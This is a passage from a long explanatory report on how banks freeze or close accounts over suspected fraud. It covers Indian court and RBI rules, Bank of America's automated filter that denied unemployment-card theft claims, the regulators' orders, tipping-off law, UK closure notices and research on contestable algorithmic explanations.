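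A mule account is different, because the rest of the balance may come from victims who haven't complained yet. The Brazilian gang described earlier moved stolen money on within minutes, so a hold on the one payment a victim had reported would have let the other payments through. In an account takeover, the rest of the balance belongs to the customer, but someone else has the password, so blocking all debits protects the customer despite the inconvenience.

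The threshold formula from the previous section can be adapted to this choice. Let p be the probability that a fraudster controls the account, L the further loss that a freeze would prevent and a hold would not, and H the extra harm that a freeze does to an innocent customer. By the same reasoning as before, a freeze has the lower expected cost when:

p > H / (H + L)

If H is €500, the figure used earlier for a customer who can't pay rent or wages, a freeze that would save another €2,000 of stolen money is justified when the probability of fraud is above 20%. If it would save only €100, the probability has to be above 83%. If it would save nothing, because the rest of the money in the account is the customer's own wages and the customer still controls the account, even strong suspicion about the deposit doesn't justify a freeze. A fraud score estimates p at best, so the bank needs separate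 evidence about L. Wells Fargo's typical practice was apparently to freeze the whole account over a suspect deposit without that evidence.

The choice also depends on how long the restriction lasts. A freeze does more harm to an innocent customer with each day, but staff can often find out within hours whether other suspicious money has arrived or someone has changed the password. A bank could block all debits briefly, then hold only the suspect sum. This would meet much of the objection, although staff would have to be available to check the account. It is uncertain how much fraud this would let through, and the Wells Fargo order doesn't include figures for fraud losses before and after the bank changed its practice.

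### What Indian courts added

Indian courts have dealt with the same choice in several recent cases. Investigators usually asked for the restraint after a fraud complaint, so the cases provide evidence about how much to restrain but little about banks' software.

The fullest ruling came from Rajasthan in August 2026. As reported by Thyagarajan, in *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*, some of the account holders had lost the use of entire accounts over disputed payments of less than ₹100, or about a dollar. The court directed that where investigators can identify the disputed amount, the bank should ordinarily hold only that amount and let the customer use the rest. It also listed reasons that could justify a complete freeze:

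- the nature of the offence
- repeated transactions
- signs of a mule account
- the account holder's conscious involvement
- difficulty in separating the stolen money from the rest

Investigators must record specific reasons for a complete freeze and give them to the bank. Most items on the list are grounds for thinking that the fraud extends beyond the one payment, so the list addresses the objection about emptying the account more precisely than the American order did.

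Other courts reached similar results. *Cyber Fraud* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports an Allahabad ruling that a lien can't extend beyond the disputed amount. *Cannot Freeze Entire Account Over ₹2K Disputed Transaction* (Das, 2026) reports that the Calcutta High Court ordered Axis Bank to unfreeze a businessman's account immediately. In *Himachal High Court directs SBI to lift complete debit freeze* (webindia123, 2026), the court ordered the bank to lift the freeze on an account holding a local land-records official's salary, but let it keep a lien on the disputed sum.

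To hold only a disputed sum, a bank needs to know the amount. The Kerala High Court (2026) gave the police one month to tell a bank how much money was in dispute. If they didn't, the bank had to lift the restraint. A restraint can also cover more than its name suggests. A student told the Delhi High Court (2026) that his bank had informed him of a lien of ₹21,674, but that he couldn't use any of the money in his account.

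### India's new rules for banks

The RBI has now drafted rules that favour narrower restraints and cover banks' own alerts, after the Supreme Court ordered it in August 2026 to set a standard procedure. Under the September draft, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026), a flag from a bank's monitoring system, including AI tools, could oblige the bank to hold a payment of ₹1,000 or more immediately. Banks were to restrain whole accounts only as a last resort.

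The final rules of 27 November give people a larger role in the decision. According to webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026), a bank may restrain a "highly suspicious" amount or account if someone appropriately senior approves. The bank must promptly tell the customer the reasons. The customer has seven days to explain, and the bank must decide within seven days of receiving the explanation. If the bank keeps the restraint, it must report the case to the police. If no authority tells the bank within 30 days to continue the restraint, it must release the money on the 31st day.

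That adds up to about six and a half weeks, compared with a maximum of 60 days in the draft. The rules have two weak points. The bank doesn't have to release the money unless its enhanced checks on the account have satisfied it. And a milder instruction that banks avoid "mechanical application" of account-level restraints appears to have replaced the "last resort" wording. The rules take effect on 1 July 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how banks will apply them. Gupta doubts that small co-operative banks can apply them well because, unlike large banks, they can't run a fraud desk around the clock. Thailand has also moved towards holding only the suspect sum.

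Meanwhile, India's Supreme Court is pressing banks to intervene more often. Roy, in *Supreme Court to vet RBI’s digital fraud regulations before notification*, reported on an October 2026 hearing in a case that began when impersonators took ₹10.5 million from an elderly couple. The judges wanted banks to suspend and verify unusual transactions, and to compensate victims in full when poor checks had let a fraud through. Suspending one payment is a mild restraint and fits well with the High Court rulings. The compensation could work against those rulings because, like Britain's reimbursement rules, it would give banks a financial reason to restrict accounts.

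## When an automated filter also decides the complaint

A customer who loses money to a thief usually complains to the bank first. At Bank of America in 2020 and 2021, software decided many of those complaints and treated some as grounds for suspecting the customer. People who reported a theft could be denied a refund and also lose access to the money still in their accounts.

These customers had lost their jobs in the pandemic. Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states, including California. The CFPB set out its findings in a consent order of 14 July 2022, which the bank accepted without admitting or denying them. A class action in California has since revealed more about how the software worked.

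### From investigators to a filter

When a customer reports an unauthorised withdrawal, the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires the bank to investigate within ten business days. The bank can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it first provisionally returns the disputed sum. The customer only has to report the withdrawal in time, and the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025).

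Until late September 2020, Bank of America's investigations could include comparing the withdrawal's location with the customer's home and habits, reviewing footage from the bank's own cash machines, and contacting the customer.

Reports of theft surged that summer. Some came from criminals who had obtained benefits by fraud and invented thefts to get more money, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The legal deadlines made this harder to manage, because a fraudster could spend a provisional credit before the investigation ended. Thieves were also robbing real claimants, whose benefit cards had only a magnetic stripe, which thieves can copy. The bank had put chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014, but said its contract with California did not provide for them in benefit cards.

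On 28 September 2020, the bank began running every report through a simple rule-based filter that checked for three indicators. If any indicator matched, the software denied the claim by recording that no error had occurred, and the bank froze the account, all without an employee investigating first.

The court has sealed the details of the other indicators, but the first is public. It matched any PIN transaction if the customer said someone else had obtained the PIN. In practice, it matched every report of a theft at a cash machine.

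The false-alarm rate was therefore 100% for honest people who reported such a theft. The indicator matched every such report, true or false, so it could not help the bank distinguish honest customers from liars. If 30% of the cash-machine reports were false, 30% of the flagged ones were false too.

Lindsay McClure's case shows how little the facts mattered. In November 2020, she received a text message about a withdrawal of $1,003 in Los Angeles while she was in El Cajon, 127 miles away. She called at once, and an employee told her to call the claims department at five the next morning. She did, and explained where she had been. An employee said a thorough investigation would take 30 to 45 business days, but the bank's denial letter was dated the next day.

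The filter stayed in use until 8 June 2021. The CFPB found that the bank had wrongly denied about 188,000 reports based on the filter alone. That figure isn't enough to calculate the filter's precision, because the order does not give the number of fraudulent reports the filter stopped.

The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation in September 2020, the bank acknowledged that determining fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable", but it went ahead without that review.

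### Reversing claims that investigators had approved

The bank also applied the filter to California claims from April to September 2020 that it had already investigated and paid, and it reversed the permanent credits on more than 11,000 of them.

One belonged to Kuang Ting Chong, who had reported a $1,000 withdrawal in July. The bank investigated and told him by letter on 2 September that his refund was permanent. It froze his account on 28 September, and on 4 October it took the $1,000 back, which left him with a negative balance. The freeze had ended by then, but his next benefit payments went towards the debt. Stephanie Moore lost a refund of $1,482.13 on the same day. One employee told her that the state had taken the money, and another told her that there had been a glitch.

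The CFPB called these reversals abusive, a legal category separate from unfairness. A practice is abusive if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their own interests. These customers had reported the theft, waited for an investigation and won, and they could do nothing to stop the bank from reversing its decision. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected the reversals only for customers who asked.

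The bank could have used the paid claims to test the filter. In more than 11,000 cases, the filter contradicted the bank's own investigators, who could use more evidence. Fraudsters had probably deceived the investigators in some of those cases. But the bank could have had staff re-examine a few hundred of them, chosen at random, to estimate the filter's error rate before taking anyone's money back.

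### How each route back failed

The first obstacle was finding out about the freeze. In its denial letters to Californians, the bank wrote that it believed the account or claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity", but did not mention that it had also frozen the account. From December 2020 it sent a second letter several days after the freeze, though some customers never received one. McClure discovered that her account was frozen when a drive-through restaurant declined her card on 20 December, and the bank's letter about the freeze was dated 1 February.

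Some freezes also came long after the complaint. Because of a fault, the bank failed to freeze flagged accounts between 4 October and 2 December. When it discovered this, it froze them on or about 17 December, except where the customer had won a reversal or had a request for reconsideration pending. A request counted only if the bank had a record of it. Azuri Moon had faxed a police report in November about a theft of $1,800. In mid-December an employee told him that the fax had not arrived, so he sent everything again. The bank froze his account on 17 December, and he lost access to his benefits for months.

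Customers could report a theft only by phone, not online or at a branch, and only one division could accept their reports. Between September and December 2020, callers waited more than an hour on average to reach it. A survey of 214 call centres that year found an average wait of 1.25 minutes, according to an expert for the customers. The bank advertised help "24 hours a day, 7 days a week", but the division closed at night and on Sundays. Moon spent about eleven hours on the phone over three days before he got through.

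Bank employees who answered the phone usually couldn't lift the freeze. The bank generally required Californians to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department, which had awarded the benefits, arguing that the department was better placed to check identities. But in July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of its calls. The bank had met the department dozens of times that summer but did not tell it about the filter or the freezes before they began. Some of the bank's agents then wrongly told customers that the state had ordered the freeze.

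Until 18 March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for customers whose complaints of particular hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. These customers may well have deserved help, but customers with the same hardship and no such contact deserved it just as much.

The bank let customers ask it to reconsider a denied claim, and this sometimes worked. J. Michael Willrich reached the claims department before dawn after several failed attempts. He said an employee told him that baseless denials were a known problem and that no human had looked at his claim. The bank repaid his $5,083.75 after 75 days. Alex Yuan also got his money back after repeated calls.

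The other seven named plaintiffs got theirs back only after they sued. McClure and another plaintiff, Roland Oosthuizen, filed suit on 26 January 2021, and the bank wrote to both the next day, saying it had reviewed their claims and would repay them. McClure's refund went into an account that was still frozen. Lawyers chose these nine people, so their experience can't show how often reconsideration worked for everyone else. The timing suggests that suing got the bank's attention when phone calls and faxes had not.

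### Why an appeal needs different evidence

In fraud detection, software or staff normally suspect a customer first, and the customer then has a chance to show that the suspicion is wrong. Bank of America merged these two stages. Customers set off its filter only by reporting a theft, and the filter's result also decided the report.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the bank lost. Let f be the share of honest customers whom the first test wrongly flags, and g the share of those mistakes that a review fails to correct. The share of honest customers who end up wrongly denied is:

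f × g

If the first test wrongly flags 20% of honest customers (f = 0.2) and the review misses a quarter of those mistakes (g = 0.25), 5% of honest customers are wrongly denied. A review that only repeats the first test on the same facts misses every mistake (g = 1), so the figure stays at 20%. The filter denied all honest customers who reported a cash-machine theft (f = 1). Reconsideration corrected some of these denials for customers who got through to the bank (g < 1), but did nothing for those who gave up.

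A second review helps when it uses evidence the first one lacked. Oosthuizen sent the bank documents showing that he was at work during some of the withdrawals. McClure's location and Chong's spending habits were also relevant to whether they were telling the truth. An investigator under the old procedure could have used such facts, but the first indicator matched regardless of what the customer said about them.

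The arrangement also shifted the burden of proof. The law required the bank to show that the customer had authorised the withdrawal, but under the filter the customer had to persuade the bank to reopen a closed case. Each denial saved the bank a refund, so the bank had a financial interest in the outcome of a test it had designed.

In its defence, Bank of America told the court that the country may never have seen a larger "epidemic of consumer financial fraud", according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. The bank could not have paid every claim without rewarding criminals, and hiring and training investigators takes time. These constraints justify an automated first sort and perhaps a short hold on disputed sums, but they are a much weaker justification for denying every cash-machine report and freezing the rest of the customer's benefits.

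### The block that customers could lift

On 18 March 2021, the bank stopped freezing flagged accounts and began to "block" them instead. The bank still allowed no transactions on a blocked card, but the customer could now prove their identity to the bank itself, which would then release the block.

This let the organisation that had imposed the restraint remove it without waiting for an agency that hardly anyone could reach. The check also produced new evidence, because most honest customers can prove who they are, while someone who obtained benefits in a stranger's name will often find it harder. It can remove many impostors before anyone starts a full investigation, but it doesn't catch a real claimant who lies about a withdrawal or a criminal with good forged documents.

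The change did not restore access by itself. The bank converted the frozen accounts of Candace Koole, Moon and Vanessa Rivera to blocked ones on 18 March, but did not unblock them until 18, 28 and 33 days later. Rivera said she had already verified her identity with the state. The filter also kept denying claims until June, so a customer could regain use of the card without getting the stolen money back.

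The *Preliminary Injunction* (2021), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 1 June, barred the bank from using the filter to decide Californians' claims or freeze their accounts. The bank and the customers' lawyers had agreed on the wording. The bank had to reopen claims it had denied on the filter's result alone, and explain the original denial to customers who had not yet proved their identity. Those customers could prove it by phone or at a branch. The bank then had to investigate within 45 days, and provisionally refund the money if it needed more than ten business days. It also had to answer calls within five minutes on average, 90% of the time.

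This procedure put the identity check before the investigation, which is a plausible way to handle the volume. It doesn't prove that the bank could have done the same in September 2020, when it had less time to prepare and reports had just surged.

### What the order required

The CFPB issued its order thirteen months after the injunction. The order contained six rules for the unemployment cards, each addressing a failure described above.

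| Failure | Rule in the order |
|---|---|
| The filter alone denied claims | The bank must not deny a claim solely on the result of an automated fraud filter |
| The filter alone triggered freezes | The bank must not freeze an account solely on such a result |
| Nobody considered the evidence | The bank must reasonably consider all relevant information, including its own records |
| The bank sent customers to the state | The bank must let Californians try to prove their identity to it directly, unless the state or the law requires otherwise |
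| Branches turned customers away | Branches must accept identity checks from Californians and help them report theft by phone |
| The bank was unprepared for the surge | The bank must assess the programme's risks, including the effect of more cardholders in future |

The order also made the bank write a compliance plan, provide enough staff to carry it out and hold its board responsible.

The first two rules depend on the word "solely". A bank could formally satisfy them by having an employee approve every result from the filter, which would change little. The third rule makes that harder in theft claims, because someone who considers the location and the camera footage is conducting a real investigation. No similar rule covers the evidence for a freeze.

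The fourth and fifth rules are probably the most valuable because they gave customers a route they could use. The sixth is preventive, but its value depends on what the bank does with the assessment. None of the six requires the bank to tell customers promptly about a freeze, even though the CFPB had criticised the bank for failing to do so. They also don't require it to measure how often a filter is wrong. This order was mainly about the evidence behind a decision, whereas the Wells Fargo order pushed that bank towards milder restraints.

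### Fines and redress

Bank of America paid $225 million in fines. Of this, $100 million went to the CFPB's fund for victims, and $125 million went to the Treasury under a separate OCC order issued the same day. According to RegReport's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed*, the OCC's order also required an oversight committee and a bank-wide system for tracking and analysing complaints. Such a system might have revealed the problem in 2020, since thousands of customers were reporting the same thing.

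Besides paying the fines, the bank had to repay the stolen money it had wrongly refused to refund. It also had to pay each affected customer a lump sum for the financial harm caused by being locked out of their account. The CFPB had found that some customers with frozen accounts faced late fees, eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. Customers whose losses exceeded the lump sum could submit evidence to an independent payment administrator for individual review.

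The lump sum spared customers from documenting every late fee, and the individual review provided for those who had lost far more than average. A third party ran the review, so customers did not have to argue about their losses with the bank that had disbelieved them. The bank still designed the method for calculating payments, though the CFPB could reject it. Customers did not have to give up the right to sue. The bank could refuse redress to people the state had disqualified from benefits, and to some whose accounts the bank had restricted on other grounds, such as a fraud inquiry with law enforcement.

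The CFPB expected redress to reach hundreds of millions of dollars, but how much the bank has paid is unclear. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California redacted the details of the redress plan in its 2025 order and noted that the review was still under way in October 2024. The bank has since told the court that it has "fully compensated" all customers in the class action "for their claim amounts". That wording covers the stolen money but does not show whether the bank also compensated customers for harms such as an eviction or a lost car.

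### The lawsuit and the orders today

The class action depends partly on that question. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act allows customers to claim three times their damages if a bank neither investigates in good faith nor provisionally refunds the money within ten business days. Bank of America argues that customers it has already repaid have no damages to triple.

Judge Gonzalo Curiel certified five classes of California customers in June 2025, and an appeals court refused that September to hear the bank's challenge. In June 2026 the bank asked the judge to break up several of the classes, citing new evidence of benefits fraud (Perera, 2026, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*). The bank had adopted the filter because it was hard to tell claimants from criminals, and it was now using the same difficulty to argue against compensating the filter's victims as a group.

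On 18 August 2026, Curiel largely rejected the bank's attempt to end the case without a trial. The case involves more than 100,000 Californians, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). They can still seek triple and punitive damages. Curiel found a genuine dispute over whether the bank had acted with "malice or oppression" but did not resolve it, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, the customers' law firm. A similar suit by customers in Nevada is going ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

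Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, reported in June that the OCC had ended its order. The CFPB's order runs until July 2027 unless the agency ends it sooner or brings an action for a violation. As of late June 2026, the agency's web page on the case listed no termination. The order's rules for California customers now have little practical effect because the state has ended its contract with the bank.

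## What the customer is told and what stays secret

Customers can't respond to a bank's suspicion until they know the bank has acted on it. One Bank of America customer learned of a freeze when a card was declined, six weeks before receiving the letter about it. Better letters would help, but criminal law sometimes forbids a bank from telling a customer everything it knows, and banks often withhold more than the law requires.

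### What a usable notice contains

A customer who receives a notice should be able to act on it without guessing. That takes six pieces of information:

- that the bank has restricted the account, and since when
- what the restriction covers, including whether wages still arrive and rent still goes out
- the reason, tied to something that happened in the account
- the evidence that would end the restriction
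- the date by which the customer must reply, and the date by which the bank must decide
- how to appeal, inside the bank and then outside it

For example, a bank could tell a customer that it blocked outgoing payments on 3 June because of a €4,200 transfer from a stranger. It could add that a sale agreement for the customer's old car would settle the matter, and that it will decide within two working days of receiving it. A customer who is told only about "unusual activity" may send a passport when the bank needs an invoice. The deadline matters too, because without one the bank could delay its decision even if the customer replies promptly.

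### What American examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 34 (Summer 2024)* reports that some American institutions blocked accounts without telling the customers. Others sent a notice that told customers to write in by post for more information, but did not say what they had to send to unfreeze the account. These findings come from examinations that CFPB staff mostly completed between April and December 2023.

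Phoning did not help much. Some institutions dropped or blocked most calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts, and others automatically forwarded those calls to a recording that gave no meaningful information. Customers went without their money for weeks or months.

The CFPB found these practices unfair, using the same legal test as in the Wells Fargo case. Customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm because they had no reason to expect their activity would trigger a freeze. In response, the institutions planned to send automatic notices explaining how to unfreeze an account. They also changed their processes so that customers could challenge a freeze by phone.

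The CFPB did not name the institutions, and it uses the plural even when a finding may concern only one. It also did not report how many customers were affected or whether software or staff imposed the freezes. But the remedies suggest that secrecy law was not the obstacle, since the institutions could fix the problem by changing their own procedures.

### Why a bank may not mention its report

When a bank sends a suspicious activity report, the authorities may want to watch the account, trace the money or arrest someone. A customer who hears about the report could move other money, destroy records or leave the country. The law therefore forbids the bank to warn the customer, which British lawyers call "tipping off". The scope of the ban varies by jurisdiction.

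| Law | What the bank may not reveal | Where the ban stops |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 | That someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or under consideration | It is an offence only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation |
| EU: Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015 | That the bank has sent or will send information to the authorities, or that a money-laundering analysis is or may be under way | The ban has no requirement of likely harm |
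| US: Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations | A report, or any information that would reveal that one exists | The underlying facts, transactions and documents are not themselves confidential |

An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 contains a similar ban to the directive's.

Under these rules, a bank may freeze an account without telling the customer why. A British bank that suspects it is holding criminal money risks committing an offence if it pays the money out. It can ask the National Crime Agency for consent, and the agency has seven working days to refuse. If the agency refuses, the bank generally has to keep holding the money for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that period. If the customer asks about the delay, an employee who explains it may be tipping them off.

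Banks also have a reason to withhold explanations from customers they have not reported, since giving them would reveal which customers they have reported. Suppose a bank restricts 100 accounts and has reported 40 of the customers. If it explains its decision to the other 60, anyone who gets no explanation can work out that the bank has reported them. If it explains nothing to anybody, each customer knows only that there is a 40% chance they have been reported.

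But the bank could protect the secret equally well by sending all 100 customers the same kind of notice, based on their own transactions and never mentioning whether a report exists. The 60 and many of the 40 would then have something to respond to. This approach would fail only where the bank can't describe the suspicious activity without endangering an investigation.

### Silence that the law does not require

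These laws don't stop a bank from telling customers that their account is frozen, which they will discover at their next purchase. A bank can also explain what the freeze covers and how to complain. When a bank closes an account for reasons unrelated to crime, it usually has no report to keep secret.

British banks have nevertheless had wide freedom to say nothing. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' disputes with financial firms, tells banks in its guidance for businesses, *Bank account closures*, that they don't have to explain a closure, though doing so can be helpful.

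Some reasons for closures would be embarrassing rather than dangerous to reveal. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) reviewed customer files and firms' policies and found "non-specific financial crime concerns", which could mean a general worry about a group of customers or about the cost of checking them more closely. A bank can tell a charity that it finds charities expensive to check without revealing anything about an investigation, but it may prefer not to because the charity could reasonably complain.

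In other cases the bank may not know its own reason. The FCA found that staff at many firms had recorded the reason for large numbers of refusals and closures as "other". Several firms changed the recorded reason after checking the files by hand, and some files were missing or too brief to show why the firm had acted. A duty to give reasons would therefore also force banks to record them when they make the decision, which would help anyone who later reviews it.

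### Whether reasons help criminals adapt

Banks argue that fraudsters who learn why the bank caught them will avoid the same mistake next time. Research on machine learning gives this concern some support. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that people who can query a model repeatedly may be able to reconstruct it, and that people who understand a model can change the details it uses. They add that people in privileged positions find this easier, so openness could widen inequality.

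How much a criminal gains depends on what the bank reveals. A criminal learns almost nothing about detection from the date of a freeze, its scope or the route of appeal. Criminals already know their own transactions, but they don't know which one the software reacted to or what its limits are.

Suppose a bank's software freezes any account that receives a cash deposit above a secret limit, which could be anywhere up to €10,240. A gang that sees only which accounts are frozen can start with a deposit of €5,120 and keep halving the remaining range. After ten deposits, it knows the limit to within €10. On average, about half of those deposits exceed the limit, so the gang loses about five accounts. A letter stating the limit would spare the gang those deposits and losses. A letter explaining that the cash deposits did not fit the customer's description of the business would help the gang much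 less, though it would reveal that cash was the problem.

Gangs can compare letters from hundreds of mule accounts, while an innocent customer sees only one. Gangs can therefore learn something even from vague reasons, especially about simple rules. A model that combines 280 features, like OCBC's, is harder to work out from a few letters.

The argument gives banks good reason to withhold exact limits, scores and the weight of each factor, but little reason to hide the freeze, the transaction in question or the documents that would help. A criminal gains little from knowing that a bank wants an invoice if the bank then phones the company that issued it. It is uncertain how much fraud would rise if banks gave fuller reasons, and Huang and Grote offer no measurements from banks.

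### The British rules on closures

Britain now requires banks to give reasons for some account closures. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), in force since 28 April 2026, requires a bank to give at least 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract for payment services, such as a current account. The notice must include an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the contract is ending, as well as how to complain to the bank and whether the customer can go to the ombudsman.

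Banks previously had to give two months' notice but didn't have to explain the closure. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) said that customers were unlikely to understand why a bank was closing their account. The ministry hoped that longer notice and better explanations under the new rules would make it easier for customers to challenge the decision or find another bank. A bank that wrote only that a customer was "outside our risk appetite" would probably not meet these rules, because the customer still wouldn't know what made them too risky. The FCA revised its guidance to match the rules shortly after they took effect, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document to reflect new rules* (2026).

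The rules cover only contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026. A customer who joined that day gets 90 days' notice and an explanation if the bank closes their account, while one who joined the day before gets two months' notice and possibly no explanation, even if the reason for closure is the same. Norton Rose Fulbright's *New termination provisions for PSR contracts* notes that banks can choose to apply the rules to customers with earlier contracts, and that the rules exclude payment contracts that are also consumer credit agreements.

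Banks can also agree with larger business customers that the rules won't apply, though not with consumers, charities or the smallest firms. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025), written for payment companies, calls this opt-out "the most obvious method of diminishing the impact" on merchants.

The new rules deal with closures, not freezes. An older provision in the Payment Services Regulations 2017 applies when a bank stops a customer's card or online access because it suspects fraud. The bank must give its reasons beforehand or immediately afterwards, unless that would compromise reasonable security measures or be unlawful.

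### The exceptions

A bank can skip some or all of the closure notice in these situations:

| Situation | What the bank may skip |
|---|---|
| It can't complete the customer checks that money-laundering law requires | The whole notice |
| It has reasonable grounds to suspect a past, present or future use of its service in connection with serious crime | The whole notice |
| It reasonably believes that the customer's dealings with a third party probably involved an offence, and that the customer used the service in connection with them | The whole notice |
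| Immigration law requires the closure, or a regulator or minister orders it | The whole notice |
| It considers that the customer's threats or harassment of staff amount to an offence | The 90 days, but it must send the notice without delay |
| The customer gave incorrect information at the start, and the bank would otherwise have refused them | The 90 days, but it must send the notice without delay |

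Other legal duties, such as the ban on tipping off, also override the rules, but only "to the extent of the conflict". A bank that must keep a report secret may therefore still have to give the customer the rest of the notice, unless one of the exceptions removes the duty to give notice altogether.

The exception for serious crime is broad. The official list of serious crimes includes fraud and money laundering. An earlier draft let banks skip the notice only if they reasonably believed such a crime was involved. Firms objected that this test would be too hard to meet, so HM Treasury changed it to "reasonable grounds to suspect". In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the English Court of Appeal described suspicion as thinking there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. The exception requires reasonable grounds as well as suspicion, but it sets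 no minimum probability and does not settle whether a software alert is enough.

That gap matters because most alerts may be false. Even the 8% chance of fraud in the earlier example is more than fanciful. If a bank treated each alert as reasonable grounds, it could close, without explanation, far more accounts belonging to innocent customers than to guilty ones.

The exception for failed checks may affect even more people who have done nothing wrong. The FCA heard, especially from charities, that customers found banks' requests for information hard to understand or satisfy. A treasurer who misreads such a request may lose the charity's account without learning that the missing answer was the cause. The bank can't wait 90 days because money-laundering law requires it to end the relationship when it can't complete the checks. But that doesn't explain why the bank need not give a reason, since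 the customer already knows that it asked for information.

### How many financial-crime closures the rules reach

Let N be the number of customer relationships that British firms end mainly for financial-crime reasons in a year (453,230 in 2024/25), s the share of closures that involve new contracts, and e the share of those that fall under an exception to the whole notice. The number of customers who must receive an explanation is then:

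N × s × (1 − e)

Nobody has published the share of closures that involve new contracts (s) or the share of those that fall under an exception (e). If s were 10% and e were 80%, about 9,000 customers a year, or 2% of the total, would have to receive an explanation. Once all contracts are new, that number would rise to about 91,000 if e stayed at 80%, or to about 23,000 if e were 95%.

The share of new contracts could rise quickly, because criminals may open accounts to use them immediately. How often banks use the exceptions depends on how seriously they take the words "reasonable grounds". A closure based on general worry about a group, or on the cost of extra checks, should not qualify, because neither is evidence about the individual customer. DLA Piper also notes that the exceptions do not cover managing reputational risk. The rules may therefore help most in the vague cases the FCA found,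 provided banks don't relabel them as suspicion.

### Which explanations help a person contest a decision

An accurate reason can still give the customer no grounds to contest the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which is narrower than the practical ability to get it changed. They ask only for evidence strong enough to start a review, not to overturn the decision. They also assume that software makes the whole decision. If an employee has the final say, the customer would need to know how that employee used the software's result.

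Their paper tests counterfactual explanations, which take the form "had X been different, you would have passed". These are easy to produce and understand, but many different ones can be true of the same decision. A company can pick the one that helps the customer least, a practice researchers call explanation hacking. Checking for discrimination also takes many answers, because a model may react to a combination of characteristics but not to any of them alone. Counting each characteristic on its own, two characteristics give three combinations to check and ten give 1,023.

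In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set a higher standard: evidence that should make the bank reverse its decision by its own principles. They distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It can fail to match the truth, as when a bank freezes an innocent person's account. It can also fail to match what the evidence supports, as when a bank freezes an account although the true probability of fraud, given the facts the bank uses, is below the bank's own threshold.

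An innocent customer can lose under this second test. A bank that counts only its own costs would use the 1% threshold calculated earlier, so freezing an account with a 2% chance of fraud would be correct by the bank's own standard. The paper deliberately does not address whether the threshold is fair.

The paper proves that counterfactuals and two other common kinds of explanation can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the customer's case. Suppose the model flags one customer and clears another who is almost identical. If similar people should get the same result, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the decision to clear the other customer.

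Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence: wrong data about the person, conflicting results from equally good models, and relevant facts missing from the model's inputs. They argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to such evidence.

### One frozen account

Suppose Maya, a wedding planner, receives €6,000 from eleven strangers in one day and sends €5,700 to a hotel that afternoon. The strangers are wedding guests paying for their rooms, but the pattern resembles that of a mule account. The bank's records still list Maya as a student. The software gives her account a score of 0.83 and freezes any account that scores above 0.80.

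The model would have scored Maya below 0.80 if she had kept the money for three days, if she had been 20 years older, or if the bank had recorded her as a wedding planner. If the bank tells her only about the three days, she learns how to avoid another freeze, but a money mule given the same explanation would learn this too. The explanation about age might support a discrimination complaint. Only the explanation about her occupation reveals that the bank's record is outdated, and there is no guarantee that the bank will choose to give it.

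Huang and Grote would let Maya ask the model a limited number of her own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They also recognise that showing her the data and asking whether it is correct is a simpler way to find an error in the records. She would immediately see that her occupation is wrongly listed as "student". Freiesleben and colleagues would also show her the data first, then let her run the model with the corrected occupation. Her score would fall below 0.80, so by its own standard the bank should lift the freeze.

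They would also tell her how much equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the bank trains 20 such models, and 14 flag Maya while 6 clear her. If the evidence supports a freeze, 6 models are wrong, and if it doesn't, 14 are, so at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. That is a good reason for a person to look at the case, though it doesn't show that she is innocent. The calculation also assumes that the data are correct. If her record wrongly says "student", all 20 models might flag her and all be wrong.

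The hotel's invoice and the guests' messages would help Maya most. The invoice explains these payments, whereas correcting her occupation doesn't, because a real wedding planner can also launder money. Checking the invoice also takes the bank much less work than training 20 models.

Some of these proposals are riskier for banks than for lenders or schools. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the correct result, and leave open what should happen when the two sides' interests conflict. If customers can test a model freely, a gang can find a secret limit without losing an account. Full access to the data could also reveal too much. OCBC's model uses police orders and dealings with people the bank has reported, so showing one customer that data could expose a report about another.

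### Partial answers to secrecy

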